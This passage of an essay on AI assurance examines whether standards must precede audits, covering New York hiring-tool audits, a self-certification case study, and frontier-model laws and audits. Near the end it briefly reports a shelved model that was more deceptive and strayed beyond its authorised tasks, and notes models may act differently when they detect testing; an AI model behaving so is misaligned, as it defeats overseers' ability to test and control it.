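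The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Enforcement may still become stricter under Sam Levine, who became commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an interest in algorithmic decision-making.

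Connecticut's law on hiring software, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that the Connecticut law requires notices instead of bias audits. Courts may consider an employer's own bias tests in a discrimination case. This approach avoids audits that nobody can fail, but applicants may never see any bias figures.

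### Where else criteria can come from

The premise that only shared standards can supply definite criteria is the weakest of the three. The airport could write precise criteria into a contract, and the US Food and Drug Administration set limits for the eye-screening software IDx-DR without any standard on the subject. However, the meaning of a pass then depends on where the criteria came from.

| Who sets the criteria | What a pass can show | What a reader still has to find out |
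|---|---|---|
| The provider | The product reached the level that its provider promised | Whether the level was high enough, and whether the provider chose it before seeing the results |
| A buyer | The product meets that buyer's needs | Whether another buyer's needs are similar |
| A regulator, case by case | Officials accepted the limits and evidence for this product | Whether officials held competing products to the same limits |
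| The publisher of a private catalogue | The assessor covered a common list of questions | Which limits the assessor used, and whether any authority accepts the result |

A private catalogue is the closest substitute for a standard, since many assessors can use the same one. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) used one to assess software that recognises emotions in faces, designed for an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. The catalogue, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, is a detailed questionnaire on fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The team covered only reliability and fairness, and for lack of time left out other subjects it had also rated as medium risk.

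The original software was no longer under development, so the team rebuilt it. This baseline version had to choose between anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right about 54 percent of the time. When the team ran it, however, its confidence in its answers was only about 27 percent, barely above the 25 percent that would come from treating all four emotions as equally likely. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability across the possible answers, was 1.38, and the maximum for four answers is ln 4, or 1.386. The model was therefore almost undecided each time. The original system's documents reported its accuracy but gave no sign of this more serious weakness, so an assessor who only read them would have missed it.

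The team then trained a larger model on more images, which it labelled by sex, race and age group to compare results. The new version was right 68.2 percent of the time, above the minimum of 60 percent, and its confidence rose to 78.7 percent. Accuracy was 69.8 percent for women and 66.2 percent for men. It was nearly 70 percent for white people and 62 percent for African-American people, a gap the team considered acceptable. For people over 70 it was only 45.6 percent. The team recorded this as a known limitation because it could not find more images of older people, who were not the installation's main audience. It concluded that the software met the catalogue's requirements on reliability and fairness.

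Another assessor could have reached a different verdict from the same catalogue and results, for example by applying the 60 percent minimum more strictly, to every age group. If the confidence figure is an average over all the test images, the new model is about ten percentage points more confident than it is accurate, which is a fault, but the team counted the increase in confidence as an improvement.

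Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that their result was not independent, because they assessed their own system. They also acknowledge that Fraunhofer's catalogue is not a harmonised standard and gives no presumption of conformity, and that completing it is not the conformity assessment the AI Act requires. For a high-risk emotion recognition system, that assessment would at present require a notified body.

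Using the catalogue still led the team to find and fix faults, and Autischer and colleagues recommend it mainly as a development tool. Developers can get this benefit long before standards are ready, but until then outsiders have less reason to trust the assessment's verdict.

### Starting with the assessors

The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), on the market for firms that assess other companies' AI, considers what to do in the meantime. It weighs up certifying or registering individual assessors, certifying their methods, and accrediting the firms. The government thought certifying people was the most promising place to start, because methods and technical standards were still immature. It planned first to bring together a group of experts to write a voluntary code of ethics, followed by work on the skills assessors need.

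The government thus accepts part of the standards-first argument, since it would be hard to certify a method before experts agree on what makes one good. But it does not conclude that firms should stop assessing AI until then. The firms' work gives future standards committees something to draw on, which is useful when there may be no state of the art to write down, as Smith said of the European standards.

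Certifying assessors, like accrediting laboratories, does not set a performance or safety limit where the standards lack one. Shared training may make assessors' judgements more consistent, but nobody yet knows by how much.

### Whether early standards fix immature methods

Some critics think early standards are harmful because they make everyone use methods that nobody has properly tried. New York's rule for scoring tools, which compares the share of each group that scores above the median, illustrates the danger. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 52 from group A and 48 from group B score above the median. The impact ratio for group B is 48/52, or 0.92, which looks fine. But if the employer interviews only the 20 people with the highest scores, and 16 are from group A and 4 from group B, the impact ratio for interviews is 4/16, or 0.25. An auditor who follows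 the rule correctly would still report 0.92, which has little to do with who gets an interview.

A method like this is hard to remove once it is in a law or standard. Auditors build their services around it, employers compare this year's figure with last year's, and a provider that has passed has no reason to want a better test.

Defenders of early standards can reply that waiting does not produce mature methods. Each provider keeps using its own method, which may be no better than the one in an early standard and is harder for outsiders to examine. The flaws in the median rule, for example, are visible to everyone. Committees can also publish provisional documents. ISO's publicly available specifications, such as the one on AI in road vehicles, last at most six years before ISO must withdraw them or convert them into a more permanent document.

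A committee can require providers to report results in a common form long before anyone knows what the limit should be. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register of audits, a standard machine-readable format, and a record of each tool's version and the dates of its data. If New York City had required these from the start, and had given employers less freedom to decide whether they were covered, researchers would by now have several years of comparable results. The city could have used those results to choose a limit, and researchers might have noticed where the median rule was misleading.

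The objection is therefore strongest against early limits and reliance on a single measure, and much weaker against early rules on what providers must record and publish.

### Frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, are the hardest case because nobody could list their intended uses and operating conditions as the airport's contract does for its gate. The gate has one task, whereas a frontier model can write software, advise patients and work for hours as an agent with access to email and bank accounts.

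The AI Act does not require conformity assessment for these models. Their developers have other duties, which for the most powerful models include evaluating and reducing *systemic risks* (risks that could affect society on a large scale). Harmonised standards could give a presumption of conformity with these duties too, but European Parliament Research reports that the European Commission had not requested any by October 2026.

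The European Commission points developers to a code of practice that independent experts drew up in 2025. The code's safety chapter requires developers who sign it to consider four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Each of these developers must write its own safety framework that states how much risk it will accept. The code therefore specifies the main risks to consider and much of the procedure, but sets few limits on acceptable risk.

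The European Commission describes the code and harmonised standards as similar practical tools, except that only standards give a presumption of conformity. A developer may still cite the code to show that it complies with the law. Withholding the presumption seems right because the code leaves so much to the developer.

Three American states have passed laws that also rely on developers' own frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and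 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

These laws mainly determine what developers must write down and report. Unless somebody produces a common standard by 2028, auditors in Illinois will probably have to rely largely on each developer's own framework.

### Audits against a developer's own framework

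Such an audit can establish some useful facts. If a framework says the developer will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, the auditor can check whether the tests took place before release, whether the results crossed the stated threshold, and whether the developer then added the safeguards it had promised. In California, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

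The audit cannot show that the framework is good enough, as with the X-ray company that set itself a low target. If one developer's framework allows a model to deceive its testers in at most 2 percent of trials and another's allows 10 percent, only the second developer may release a model that deceives them in 5 percent.

Developers can also change their frameworks. California requires them to publish and justify any important change, but does not forbid them from weakening a limit. The auditor therefore has to state which version of the framework applied on the day of each release.

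Recent reviews of the AI company Anthropic give some idea of what an outside assessor can add. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, which applies if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. METR, an independent AI evaluator, received access to internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the increase. In a separate review, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

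Readers of the August report could hardly have found this out themselves, so access to internal data mattered. But Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the removal prevents other experts from checking how METR reached its estimate. A regulator could reduce this problem by giving a second assessor confidential access to the same data.

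On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Counting expectations is sensible because it lets the company act before the danger arrives, but it also makes the threshold harder to audit. Two assessors with the same data could agree on how fast models have improved and still disagree about next year's progress. METR's reviews also leave open whether Anthropic set the threshold in the right place.

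A developer's own criteria can stop it from releasing a model. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

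OpenAI's decision must have been expensive, and it counts against the cynical view that companies adopt only criteria they know they can meet. But OpenAI also set the criteria and judged the results itself.

An audit against a framework also depends on the tests, and a model may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it.

Auditors could compare developers more easily if all developers had to run some of the same tests and report the results in the same form, even if each kept its own limits. The government institutes that have run joint tests of language models and agents have begun to work out how to do this. With a common test of a few dangerous abilities, auditors could see when one developer accepts a rate of deception that another rejects, though the test would not establish that a model was safe.

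### The version of the claim that survives

The claim that standards must come first is false in its original form. Assessors have found serious faults in AI systems without having standards to apply, regulators have made reasonable decisions about individual products, and some laws set their own limits. If everyone had waited for standards committees, the committees would also have had less experience to draw on.

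It is much harder to reject the narrower claim that somebody must fix and publish criteria before an assessor issues a certificate that strangers are meant to rely on. The criteria must be precise enough for another competent assessor to reach the same verdict. They must cover the object, the measure, the test data, the limit and the decision rule, since New York's experience shows that a precise formula achieves little without the rest. A legislature, a regulator or a buyer can write them, and so can a provider if the certificate claims only that the provider did what it promised.

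A certificate can also show that a product is good enough, or better than a competitor's, only if the same criteria apply to all the products and someone other than their providers has approved the limits. This is what people usually want from a standard, whatever the document is called. No such criteria exist yet for frontier models, so the Illinois auditors who start work in 2028 may be able to certify that a developer followed its framework, but not that its model is safe.
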